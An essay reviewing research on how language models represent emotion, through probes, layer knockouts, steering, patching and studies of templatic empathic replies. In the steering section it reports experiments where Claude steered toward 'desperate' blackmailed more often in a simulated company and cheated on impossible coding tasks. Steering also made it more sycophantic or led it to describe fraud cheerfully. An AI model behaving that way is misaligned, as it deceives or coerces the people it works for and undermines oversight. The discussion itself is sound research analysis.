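| Dancing at a birthday party | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The total for optimism with joy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.0 × 0.8 = 0.20. Optimism with itself gives 0.16, and joy with itself gives 0.89. Joy therefore makes up 0.20/0.36, or 56%, of everything optimism occurs with, while optimism makes up 0.20/1.09, or 18%, of everything joy occurs with. The algorithm makes optimism a child of joy if the 56% exceeds a chosen threshold and is larger than the 18%.

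GPT-2, a small early model, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights produced progressively larger and deeper trees, and the largest model's tree grouped emotions much as people had in a 1987 study. Okawa and colleagues also applied the algorithm to wine aromas to show that it works in other domains. This suggests that the trees measure organised knowledge of how people use a family of words. Such knowledge is useful for reading emotion, but a model could learn it either from a psychology textbook or from many novels.

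The missing tree in GPT-2 looks like emergence as machine-learning researchers often use the term, where small models lack an ability and large ones have it. Keeman cites a warning by Schaeffer and colleagues that the choice of metric can create such jumps. Suppose a test gives credit only to a model that identifies the emotion in ten stories out of ten. If accuracy on a single story rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect set goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model was improving throughout.

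Okawa and colleagues' trees also depend on a cutoff, because they include only links that pass a threshold. They found the same trend at other thresholds, which supports the result. But their main measure of complexity adds up the depths of all the emotions in the tree, so it grows whenever a model gives noticeable probability to more emotion words. GPT-2 also differs from the Llama models in training data as well as size. Keeman's continuous scores on keyword-free stories rose only gradually with size, so there is little sign that sensitivity to emotion suddenly appears at a particular model size.

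A second experiment shows how much the scoring can matter. Okawa and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of the 135 emotions without using the word for it, and asked Llama 405B to name the emotion. It gave the intended word 15.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 87.1% when they counted any word from the same broad group as correct, using six groups.

They then asked the model to answer as people from various demographic groups. Accuracy was lower for female, Black, low-income and less educated personas than for male, White, high-income and highly educated ones, and lower still for combinations such as a low-income Black woman. The model tended to label negative emotions as shame when given an Asian persona and as guilt when given a Hindu one. For physically disabled personas, it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. Okawa and colleagues compared these results with people's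 answers and found broadly similar patterns, with exceptions such as gender.

The model learned to associate disability with frustration from human text, not from a rule written by a developer, so the association is as emergent as the trees. Yet it makes the model less sensitive to how somebody feels, because a group label shifts the model's answer away from the situation in the scenario.

### What base models already contain

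Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it helps separate what prediction produced from what post-training added. In all three of Keeman's pairs, probes identified the emotion in keyword-free stories slightly better on the base model than on the assistant, so post-training evidently didn't create the information.

Keeman suggests that it reorganises the information instead. In the base version of Llama-8B, activations clustered more by whether a text contained emotion words than by its emotion, while in the assistant version they clustered more by emotion. But Gemma-9B changed in the opposite direction, and the clusters were faint in all the models, so the evidence doesn't support a general effect.

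Hollowell repeated part of Anthropic's work on emotion vectors with the base version of Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell used the same 171 emotions and design, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and chose the layer in advance, two-thirds of the way through the network. The main direction of variation among Gemma's vectors correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation for arousal was similar to Claude's, at 0.67 compared with 0.66, but only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

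Gemma has no assistant training, so that training can't have produced the geometry. However, much of the geometry was already present before the first layer, in the fixed list of numbers that the network looks up for each token. There, the correlation was 0.48 with pleasantness but only 0.18 with arousal. Those lists are also a result of training, so this part of the geometry is still emergent. But it is knowledge about words, like that in Barenholtz's static vectors, and it is present before the network processes any situation.

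The vectors do more than detect words. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector's activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The other peaks are not always informative, since at least 52% of the vectors reached their maximum on tokens whose form shows that they carry no concept. Keeman's stories are still the better evidence that base models can detect emotion from events.

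*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) replicates the finding in models from other developers. It covers Apertus-8B, whose developers have published its training data and code, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Both are assistants, so the study can't show what base models contain. Pleasantness was again the main direction, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are the best results from 31 and 40 layers respectively, so they look somewhat stronger than results from a layer chosen beforehand would.

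In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply, whereas in Gemma it peaked early and collapsed soon afterwards. For arousal, the correlations depended on which model wrote the stories. They exceeded 0.4 in both models with stories by Gemma and stayed at or below 0.21 with stories by Apertus. If developers had built in this structure, one would expect a more orderly pattern. Networks that each learned their own way of predicting human text could easily differ like this.

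### How much of the manner developers design

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on neutral questions and emotionally charged prompts. They measured emotion vector activations at the colon just before the reply, where activations predict the reply's tone. The two models' values correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones, so the base model's values account for about 45% of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's on charged prompts. Post-training therefore has more influence on these activations in emotionally charged conversations, where empathy matters most.

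Post-training changed the activation of the emotion vectors in much the same way on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. Activation rose for emotions such as brooding, reflective, vulnerable and gloomy, and fell for playful, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The changes on the two kinds of prompt correlated at 0.90, although they were somewhat larger on the charged ones. Post-training therefore seems to have lowered the model's emotional register in general. If it had mainly taught the model how to treat people in distress, its effect on ordinary questions should have been quite different.

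The correlation describes averages, and particular prompts can depart from them. The researchers also used the same vectors for both models and assumed that the vectors meant the same thing in each, so they could have missed emotional information that the base model represents in other directions.

The replies show the change in tone. One user says they have stopped talking to most people because the AI is the only one who really listens. The base model's reply expresses appreciation for the user's trust before concern about isolation, while the post-trained model's reply starts with the concern. When a user calls the AI basically perfect, the base model's reply sounds flattered and modest, while the post-trained model's reply describes such praise as a bit uncomfortable.

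Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the shift reflects training away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility. Anthropic presumably wanted less flattery but is less likely to have wanted gloom, which may be what remains of human emotional expression once training discourages the exuberant and spiteful kinds. In transcripts from the model's training, the "panicked" vector became active when a search for a username found nothing, and it is hard to imagine a guideline that requires that. Developers set goals for the assistant's manner, and the network meets them using what it learned from human writing, which also produces side effects.

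Developers influence the base model too. When asked how it feels about Anthropic one day retiring it, the base model replied in the voice of an AI assistant made to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". That slogan is not in the question, so it must have come from the training text. Some of a base model's polite, measured manner may come from earlier chatbots, because conversations with them and descriptions of them are now part of that text.

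### Disabling one layer at a time

Keeman tested which parts a network relies on to recognize emotion. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which transforms the attention part's output at each token separately. In each knockout, Keeman set one part's output to zero and measured how much worse the model became at naming the emotion in a text. A part counted as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%.

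| Model | Layers | Critical attention parts, emotion words present | Critical attention parts, no emotion words | Critical feed-forward parts, emotion words present | Critical feed-forward parts, no emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, assistant | 16 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 1B, base | 16 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 8B, assistant | 32 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, base | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
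| Gemma 9B, assistant | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The small assistant can lose almost any one of its 16 attention parts and still recognise an emotion that the text names. When the text doesn't name the emotion, 12 of the 16 are critical. Removing the attention part in layer 9 did the most damage, cutting accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. In the 9B models, no attention part was critical for either kind of text.

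Keeman uses the word "distributed" too loosely by applying it to both cases. Finding twelve critical parts suggests that the processing needs every one of them, while finding none suggests that the processing is redundant, with other parts taking over when one fails.

Even the chain is uncertain, because a small model that can barely tell grief from fear without the words may get the right answer by such a narrow margin that almost any disturbance will make it wrong. The count of 12 would then measure how close the decisions were, not how many layers contribute to them.

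Redundancy in the large models counts in favour of distributed processing, since a system with one crucial emotion detector should fail when a knockout removes it. But a network could also contain several copies of the same crude detector, just as a program with ten copies of ELIZA's list of sad words would still work after losing one. The comparison across model sizes also has a simpler weakness. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so a knockout removes only one contribution, and one layer in 42 is a smaller share of that total than one in 16. The 20% cutoff adds the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, because it would miss ten parts whose removal each reduced performance by 19%.

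Knocking out several layers at once would show how much redundancy there is. Repeating the knockouts on a task unrelated to emotion would show whether large models are especially robust when processing feelings or more robust in general.

### Whether single neurons have single jobs

Disabling a whole layer can't show how information is arranged among the units inside it. For years, the leading view was that networks use superposition, in which each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts so that the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. For example, an often-cited neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On this view, an emotion could exist only as a pattern across many neurons, none of which would mean much alone.

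Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed shapes, which cats and cars both have. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

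Other studies support this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model and increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions at any moment depend mostly on a small minority of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the causes of particular behaviours and found that they could explain them as compactly with neurons as with the artificial features researchers had built to replace neurons.

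Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also worries that neurons which make sense individually could do something unexpected in combination, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects to comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project could interpret in 2023, since the two figures measure different things. Cammarata has since gone back to the 2023 model and now estimates that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This estimate and the 1.7% figure come from the same model, but the methods still differ.

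None of this work is about emotion. Other researchers have reported neurons that respond selectively to emotional text, but Keeman notes that one team acknowledged its neurons might be responding to related words or sentence patterns.

The new evidence mostly challenges the idea that each unit takes part in many concepts, but it is largely compatible with each concept involving many units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

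If emotions work like facts, a model might represent the grief in the message about the two plates using one neuron for funerals and another for shared meals. Each neuron would be easy to interpret, but the information that this person is grieving would be in the combination. This is compatible with an emotion vector, because many neurons can each add a little to the same direction.

### Templates can be emergent and distributed too

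Distributing a rule across a network's weights makes the rule harder to find and edit, but no more sensitive to what people mean. If someone trained a small network on ELIZA's conversations until it reproduced them perfectly, the rule about SAD and UNHAPPY would be spread across thousands of weights, and the network would still offer condolences to a user who wrote "I am not sad". Conversely, a single neuron could in principle respond to any form of bereavement, however the writer described it.

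Knowing that the processing is emergent rules out more than knowing that it is distributed. A response that nobody specified in advance isn't scripted in the way Woebot's lines were. The evidence from base models also makes a written script a poor explanation for what language models do with emotional text. But a response that nobody specified can still be a learned template. Nobody scripted the standard phrases of sympathy that Lv and colleagues found in models' replies, or Llama's association between disability and frustration.

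A more informative comparison would track sensitivity to the situation itself as a model develops. Developers save copies of a network at intervals during training, and researchers could test each copy on the two Tylenol doses or the two sentences about Ana and Ben. If a network learned to produce fluent condolences long before it could tell which person was disappointed, its early sympathy would have been a template, and the saved copies would show when, if ever, its sympathy began to depend on the situation.

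## Changing the internal state and watching the reply

Saved copies of a network could show when it began to distinguish a safe dose of Tylenol from a dangerous one, but not whether its replies depend on that distinction. To test that, researchers keep the message the same, change the network's activations, and see whether the reply changes.

### Steering and patching

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while the model is running. Suppose researchers have an emotion vector v for fear. They choose a layer and, at each token, replace its activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A negative α steers away from fear. The later layers compute from the altered activations, and the researchers compare the resulting reply with one the model writes without steering.

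Activation patching uses activations from another text instead of an artificial push.

1. Researchers run the model on a source text, such as a story about a betrayal, and save the activations at one layer and token.
2. They run it again on a target text, such as a story about a bereavement.
3. At the same layer and the matching token, they overwrite the target's activations with the saved ones and let the model finish.
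4. They check whether the model's answer has moved from grief towards anger.

If the answer changes, the copied activations contained something that the rest of the network uses. A probe can't show this because it only reads the activations.

An experiment on Claude's preferences shows that probing and steering can give different results. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and rated each activity from its choices on the Elo scale used in chess. The more active the "blissful" vector was while Claude read about an activity, the more Claude tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). Adding the vector in a middle range of layers raised an activity's rating by an average of 212 points, enough for Claude to choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had previously liked equally. The correlation was similar at every depth in the network,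 so a probe would have found the same information in the other layers, but steering there had little effect.

Interventions can also mislead. A strong push can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Patching has a subtler problem: hidden interaction effects, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses. For example, if two parts of a network carry the same information, patching either one alone may change nothing, even though the model relies on the pair.

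### Changing who is responsible

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative intervention on how a model infers emotion. The researchers used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events, labelled with the emotion that the people concerned reported. Those people also rated the events on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who was responsible for it, so the labels and ratings didn't depend on onlookers. For each model, the researchers analysed only the descriptions it had labelled correctly, so their results concern how models reach right answers.

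Tak and colleagues first used patching to find where ten open models infer emotion, copying activations at the last token before the answer, five layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the output of the attention parts transferred the source's emotion only around layers 9 to 11. The feed-forward parts mattered in slightly later layers. The effect also peaked in the middle layers of the other models. They infer that attention gathers emotional information from the story into the last token at this depth, and that the feed-forward parts then process it. A control task about syntax depended on the final layers instead, so the middle layers aren't crucial for every task.

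The location is approximate, since five layers are almost a third of this model. It is also less clear which words supply the information. Tak and colleagues found that attention from the last token turned to emotionally important words at layer 9. Keeman found that attention went mostly to punctuation, the marker at the start of the text and the sample answers in the prompt, whether or not the text contained emotion words.

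The next experiment changed an appraisal. Suppose someone writes, "The gate was open when I got home, and the dog was gone." According to appraisal theory, the writer's emotion depends partly on who was responsible. The writer will probably feel angry if the builders left the gate open, guilty if the writer did, and sad if it was nobody's fault.

Tak and colleagues trained a linear probe for each appraisal and used its weights as a direction for steering. But appraisals overlap. If the events people blame on others are mostly unpleasant, the direction for "someone else was responsible" will also point towards unpleasantness. The researchers therefore removed the part of each direction that the other appraisals could account for.

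For example, suppose a network has two activations, the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0), and the direction for someone else's responsibility is (−0.6, 0.8). The overlap between the directions is −0.6. Subtracting −0.6 × (1, 0) from the responsibility direction leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. In this example, the message about the dog produces the activations (−2, 0). The network scores sadness as −1.2 times the first activation, anger as the second activation minus the first, and guilt as minus the sum of the two.

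| Someone else's responsibility | Activations | Sadness | Anger | Guilt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (−2, 0) | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | Sadness |
| Raised by 2 | (−2, 2) | 2.4 | 4 | 0 | Anger |
| Lowered by 2 | (−2, −2) | 2.4 | 0 | 4 | Guilt |

With the original direction, raising responsibility by 2 would have given (−3.2, 1.6). The answer would still have been anger, but partly because the event would have looked more unpleasant.

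When Tak and colleagues strengthened the representation of other people's responsibility at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the model answered "anger" more often, and when they weakened it, the model answered "guilt" more often. Strengthening the representation of pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while weakening it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. The same changes gave results that made no psychological sense in earlier layers and had no effect in late layers.

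In the first of these results, the model seems to use something like the distinction in appraisal theory. A general control on tone couldn't explain the result, because anger and guilt are both unpleasant. Making the text gloomier wouldn't favour one when responsibility goes up and the other when it goes down.

Another test is hard to interpret because the paper's text and chart caption disagree. The researchers raised pleasantness and other people's responsibility together. In the text they report more pride and no further joy, but in the caption they report more joy. Joy fits the theory better, because people usually feel proud of what they did themselves.

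A deeper doubt, which Tak and colleagues partly raise themselves, is that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model. Angry people usually blame someone, so a probe trained to detect blame may partly have learned to detect anger, and steering along its direction would then produce anger directly. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model who left the gate open. If it still could not say but called the writer angry, the intervention would have changed the emotion without changing the appraisal. The appraisal experiments also used only one very small model, whose whole output was a single emotion word.

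### Patches from the wrong emotion

Keeman used patching to test whether stated grief and implied grief have compatible representations. Patching succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of attempts between two texts with emotion words, and in 44.6% to 62.5% between two keyword-free stories. Chance was 12.5%. Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into keyword-free stories. When both texts conveyed the same emotion, the best success rate was 87.5% in each of the three models reported in detail. When the emotions differed, such as a patch from a text about rage into a story about grief, the best rate was 100%.

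It seems odd that the wrong emotion works better than the right one. Keeman suggests that the patch carries no particular emotion, only a "salience signal" that marks the text as emotionally important. This signal supposedly helps the model process the story more accurately and identify its emotion from the text.

The salience explanation conflicts with how the paper defines success. Keeman counts a patch as successful if the model's answer shifts towards the *source's* emotion, so a 100% success rate means that patches from rage texts moved the answers for grief stories towards rage. The patches therefore carried a specific emotion. Under the salience explanation, the model would instead have identified the story's own emotion.

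| Answer after a rage patch in a grief story | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Rage | The patch carried a specific emotion |
| Grief, more often than with no patch or a patch from a neutral text | The patch carried a general signal of emotional importance |
| Grief, just as often as with no patch | The patch did little |

The published definition favours the first row, as the patching method would lead us to expect. Keeman patched the last token before the answer, replacing all of its activations at the chosen layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best layer was the 26th of 32, by which point those activations probably contain most of the model's decision. Tak and colleagues also found that such patches reliably transfer the source's emotion when applied at the middle layers or later.

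The definition may also explain why same-emotion patches did slightly worse. If the model already answers "grief", a patch from another grief text can't move it much further in that direction. But the difference comes from a single failure, since patching worked in seven of the eight same-emotion pairs (87.5%) and all 17 different-emotion pairs (100%). One failure placed at random among the 25 pairs would fall in the same-emotion group about a third of the time.

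A salience signal is therefore a possible interpretation, but not the most natural one. Patches from neutral texts would test it, but Keeman reports none. If the first row is right, the experiment supports a stronger claim than Keeman makes, because activations from a text that names rage would be specific enough to change the model's reading of a story that names no emotion.

### Changing the tone of the output

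The experiments on emotion labels reveal little about what a model writes to a user, but several studies have changed the emotional character of whole sentences. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Chenxi Wang and colleagues looked for emotion circuits, sets of neurons and attention heads that together produce emotional expression. Sofroniew and colleagues, who single out that study for its detail about mechanisms, report that intervening on the circuits changed the emotional content of the output. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues built steering vectors from interpretable features that they associated with emotion words in English and Chinese. They report that these vectors changed the emotion the models expressed while the text stayed natural.

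Steering doesn't always leave the text intact. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct along the direction a probe had used to separate anger from joy, using the prompt "Write one sentence." Three people who didn't know the steering direction rated 80 of the resulting sentences from 1 to 10.

| Steered towards | Emotional tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence (10 = natural prose) |
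|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The experiment was very successful at producing an angry tone, but the "angry" sentences were nearly unintelligible, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. An angry person can still write a clear letter of complaint. The intervention evidently pushed the model towards swearing and damaged its ability to write intelligibly.

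Choi and Weber suggest that the push moved the activations into a region the network had never encountered, or that post-training had weakened its ability to write from an angry state. They steered half the sentences through a neutral state first to avoid this problem, but those sentences were no more coherent. They tried only one steering strength, so a gentler push towards anger might have worked.

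Claude's reply depended on the strength of the steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to describe defrauding elderly people and steered it weakly towards "blissful", it still refused. At three times that strength, it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At five times, it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The middle setting is the most informative because the model was still writing about the fraud but judged it differently.

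### More and less "loving"

The most revealing interventions on replies to users steer Claude's "loving" vector, which became more active just before the reply whatever the user had expressed. Steering can show whether the vector influences the reply or merely accompanies it.

In one test, a user claims to have painted a flood six months before it happened and a person before meeting them, and is now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explains that people remember coincidences and forget misses. It acknowledges the fear, suggests sealing a dated painting as a test, and recommends talking to someone about the anxiety.

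When steered towards "loving", Claude suggests that the user may have extraordinary intuition, calls the paintings a gift and encourages the user to paint sunrises and mended hearts. When steered away from "loving", it makes most of the same sceptical points as the normal reply, but more bluntly, and it never mentions the fear. Steering away from "calm" produces an even worse reply, in which Claude swears at the user, diagnoses a breakdown and demands that the user see a psychiatrist immediately.

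These are single replies, but Sofroniew and colleagues found the same trade-off when they scored a larger set of conversations. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it shouldn't, while steering away from them made it harsher. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72% of runs. It also made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing.

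The vectors therefore influence what the model decides and endorses as well as how it sounds. Still, the "loving" results look more like a learned template than a representation of the user's situation. The user was frightened by a false belief, and turning the vector up made the reply warmer but less useful, because it encouraged the user to keep that belief. Only the unsteered reply, out of the four, took the fear seriously without endorsing the belief or exaggerating the danger, and the amount of "loving" alone doesn't explain that balance.

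Another set of experiments distinguishes having a feeling from showing it. In one scenario, David's grandmother died last week, and his friend Alice asks whether she can help. Normally, the model has David say that he feels lost. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "sad", David was excited and glad to see Alice. When they steered it towards a separate vector for sadness that a speaker feels but doesn't express, David insisted that he was fine and needed to be alone. The model can therefore write a concealed emotion differently from an absent one. But both interventions changed how David behaves, and neither was a test of whether Alice would notice what he was hiding.

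### Changing the estimate of the user's feelings

A helper needs to respond to the other person's emotion, which is different from expressing it. Sofroniew and colleagues came closest to testing this with their "other speaker" vectors, which represent the emotion of whoever isn't currently speaking. They gave Claude only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and used vectors to steer its reply. With the vector for its own fear, Claude said it didn't know what to do and begged for help. With the vector for the other speaker's fear, it told the user they were safe. It also reassured a supposedly nervous user and apologised to a supposedly angry one.

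These replies are consistent with the vectors representing an estimate of the user's feelings, but the apology has a simpler explanation. Among the vectors for the assistant's own emotions, those most similar to "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", so the researchers may just have made the assistant more apologetic. The reassuring reply in the nervous case is harder to explain this way, because the closest vectors there are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".

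However, the evidence is thin. The paper gives one sample reply for each emotion, and some are garbled. For example, with the vector for a surprised user, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. A bare greeting also contains no problem to solve, so nobody could judge whether the help suited the person.

Tak and colleagues changed a model's estimate of what somebody felt, but their model only named an emotion. Most of the other experiments changed the emotion expressed in the output. The missing experiment would alter only the model's estimate of the user's feelings and check whether its help changes to fit.

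The message about the two plates would be a good test case because it makes the writer's feelings only partly clear. The second plate may be a comfort, or every dinner may be a reminder of the loss. Researchers could collect messages on other subjects in which events make one of these feelings clear without naming it, and use them to find a direction in the model's internal state that separates the two. They would then steer the model both ways along that direction while it answered the original message.

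| Steered towards | If the direction controls tone | If it carries an estimate of the writer's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| The plate is a comfort | Brighter wording, same advice | Leaves the habit alone and perhaps asks about the person who died |
| Dinner is painful | Sadder wording, same advice | Offers help with mealtimes, such as eating with a friend |

The comparison would need several controls. Adding a random vector of the same length would show the effect of any disturbance that size, and adding a vector for the assistant's own sadness would show the effect of a change in tone. The steered model should still answer correctly that there are two plates and that the funeral was a month ago. If the message also mentioned a daughter who wants the second plate put away, steering should not change how the reply treats her feelings.

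People who didn't know which way the researchers had steered the model would then match each reply to one of the two situations. Ideally they would be bereaved people who have been in one of those situations and can say which reply would have helped. They would also rate the warmth of each reply, so that the researchers could compare equally warm replies that offered different help.

The researchers should also remove the direction when the model answers messages that make the feeling clear. If the help becomes generic, the model normally needs the information the direction carries. If the help still fits the writer's feelings, the model must be getting that information some other way, perhaps by drawing on the message text again as it writes. A single direction could also miss a more complicated representation of those feelings. Patching would partly solve this problem, because activations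 copied from a message in which dinner is clearly painful would include whatever the network had stored at those tokens, in any form.

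## Studies of the replies people receive

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet. Researchers know much more about the replies models write with unaltered activations, because anyone can collect them and ask people what they think. A learned template should be detectable in the wording, and a model that tracks how someone feels should change its reply when the feeling changes.

### Ten tactics in a familiar order

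In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the phrases of supportive replies into ten tactics to see whether the replies followed a template. The examples below answer the message about the two plates.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | I'm so sorry. |
| Paraphrasing | P | You still lay a place for someone who won't be there. |
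| Validation | V | Lots of people do that for months. |
| Empowerment | E | You'll find your way through this. |
| Advice | A | You could ask a friend over to eat with you. |
| Information | I | Everyday routines often bring grief back. |
| Reappraisal | R | Setting the plate may be a way of remembering. |
| Self-disclosure | – | I did the same after my mother died. |
| Assistance | – | I could come round on Thursday. |
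| Questioning | – | What are the evenings like? |

The researchers began with 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven freelancers with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote 303. Human readers marked the tactics in all of them. In a second study, newer models from the same three families wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 posts. The researchers compared these with the most popular comment of at least 100 words on each post, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the tactics. In total, they analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

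The researchers coded each reply as a string of letters and searched for a pattern that fits as many strings as possible. Most AI replies begin with `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. A question mark makes the item before it optional, square brackets stand for any one of the letters inside them, and a plus sign means one or more times. These replies may open by expressing emotion (X), and then they paraphrase (P), validate (V), or do both in any order. They may then express emotion or offer encouragement (E), and they go on to give advice (A), give information (I), or paraphrase again.

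Here are two invented replies that fit this opening.

| Part of the pattern | Tactic | A reply to this message | A reply to almost any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `X?` | X | I'm so sorry. | I'm so sorry. |
| `[PV]+` | P | You still lay the table for two. | You're going through a painful time. |
| | V | After only a month, of course you do. | It's completely normal to feel this way. |
| `[XE]?` | E | You're still cooking dinner, which takes some doing right now. | You're stronger than you know. |
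| `[AIP]+` | A | If the second plate is company, leave it there. If it hurts, try eating in another room. | Try talking to someone you trust. |
| | I | Routines built for two can take a long time to change. | Grief takes time. |

Both replies produce the string XPVEAI, but only the one on the left uses what the writer said and allows for two ways the writer might feel. The letters encode each phrase's function but not its content. A learned template would therefore likely produce matching strings, but so would a system that works out the situation and then answers in a conventional order. Gueorguieva and colleagues say that the replies often refer back to the person's own story and are not like an automated voicemail message.

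The full template continues after the opening with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`. A shorter reply also matches if it ends at the end of the opening or of one of these later groups.

| Writer | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Psychology-trained people | 40.3% | 81.7% |
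| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The researchers built the template from the replies in the top half of the table, so the bottom half is the fairer test. There, the template matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies, compared with 83% to 90% in the first study.

The template is less restrictive than it looks, because the groups `[VXER]` and `[AIP]` together contain all seven lettered tactics, so any sequence of those tactics alternates between the two groups. After a matching opening, a reply can fail to match only by asking a question, offering personal help or sharing an experience before the template runs out. For the psychology-trained writers, the share of matching replies fell from 61.0% for the opening alone to 40.3% for the whole template. For GPT-4 Turbo it fell only from 88.1% to 83.2%. The main finding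 is therefore that the models nearly always begin by acknowledging the person and seldom ask questions, offer personal help or share experiences.

Some of these omissions are easy to excuse, because a language model has no loss of its own to describe and can't visit anyone. By contrast, 68.2% of the Reddit comments included a personal experience. The lack of questions matters more. In the first study, at most 10.9% of any model's replies included a question. A question would be the most direct way to find out whether the habit described in the message about the plates comforts or hurts.

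However, the prompt gave the models little reason to ask questions. They were told to act as a peer supporter and write a single reply of 100 to 150 words, with no sign that the other person would answer. The freelancers were told to write as a close friend and had no target length. The models often exceeded the limit (GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers), but the shared instruction probably still made their replies more alike. The comparison was also between many replies from each model and replies from many different people. Someone who wrote a thousand letters of condolence would probably settle into a pattern too, but a sample with one letter from each of a thousand people wouldn't show it.

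Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using one template in many contexts implies, almost by definition, some insensitivity to context. That is true of the order of tactics, but the content of the replies has to be tested separately, since a doctor can ask every patient the same opening questions and still reach different diagnoses. The models tested also date from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers could not study what happens when a chatbot remembers a user or adopts a persona.

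### Well-liked replies

In the first study, 500 people also rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, and the psychology-trained writers averaged 3.71.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared AI replies with human ones. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effects in that review favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If the ratings follow bell curves, a g of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time, and the human reply would score higher the rest of the time.

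People value an empathic reply less when they think AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies about their own emotional experiences. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Participants who believed a person wrote it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected, without any prompting, that the supposed human had used AI.

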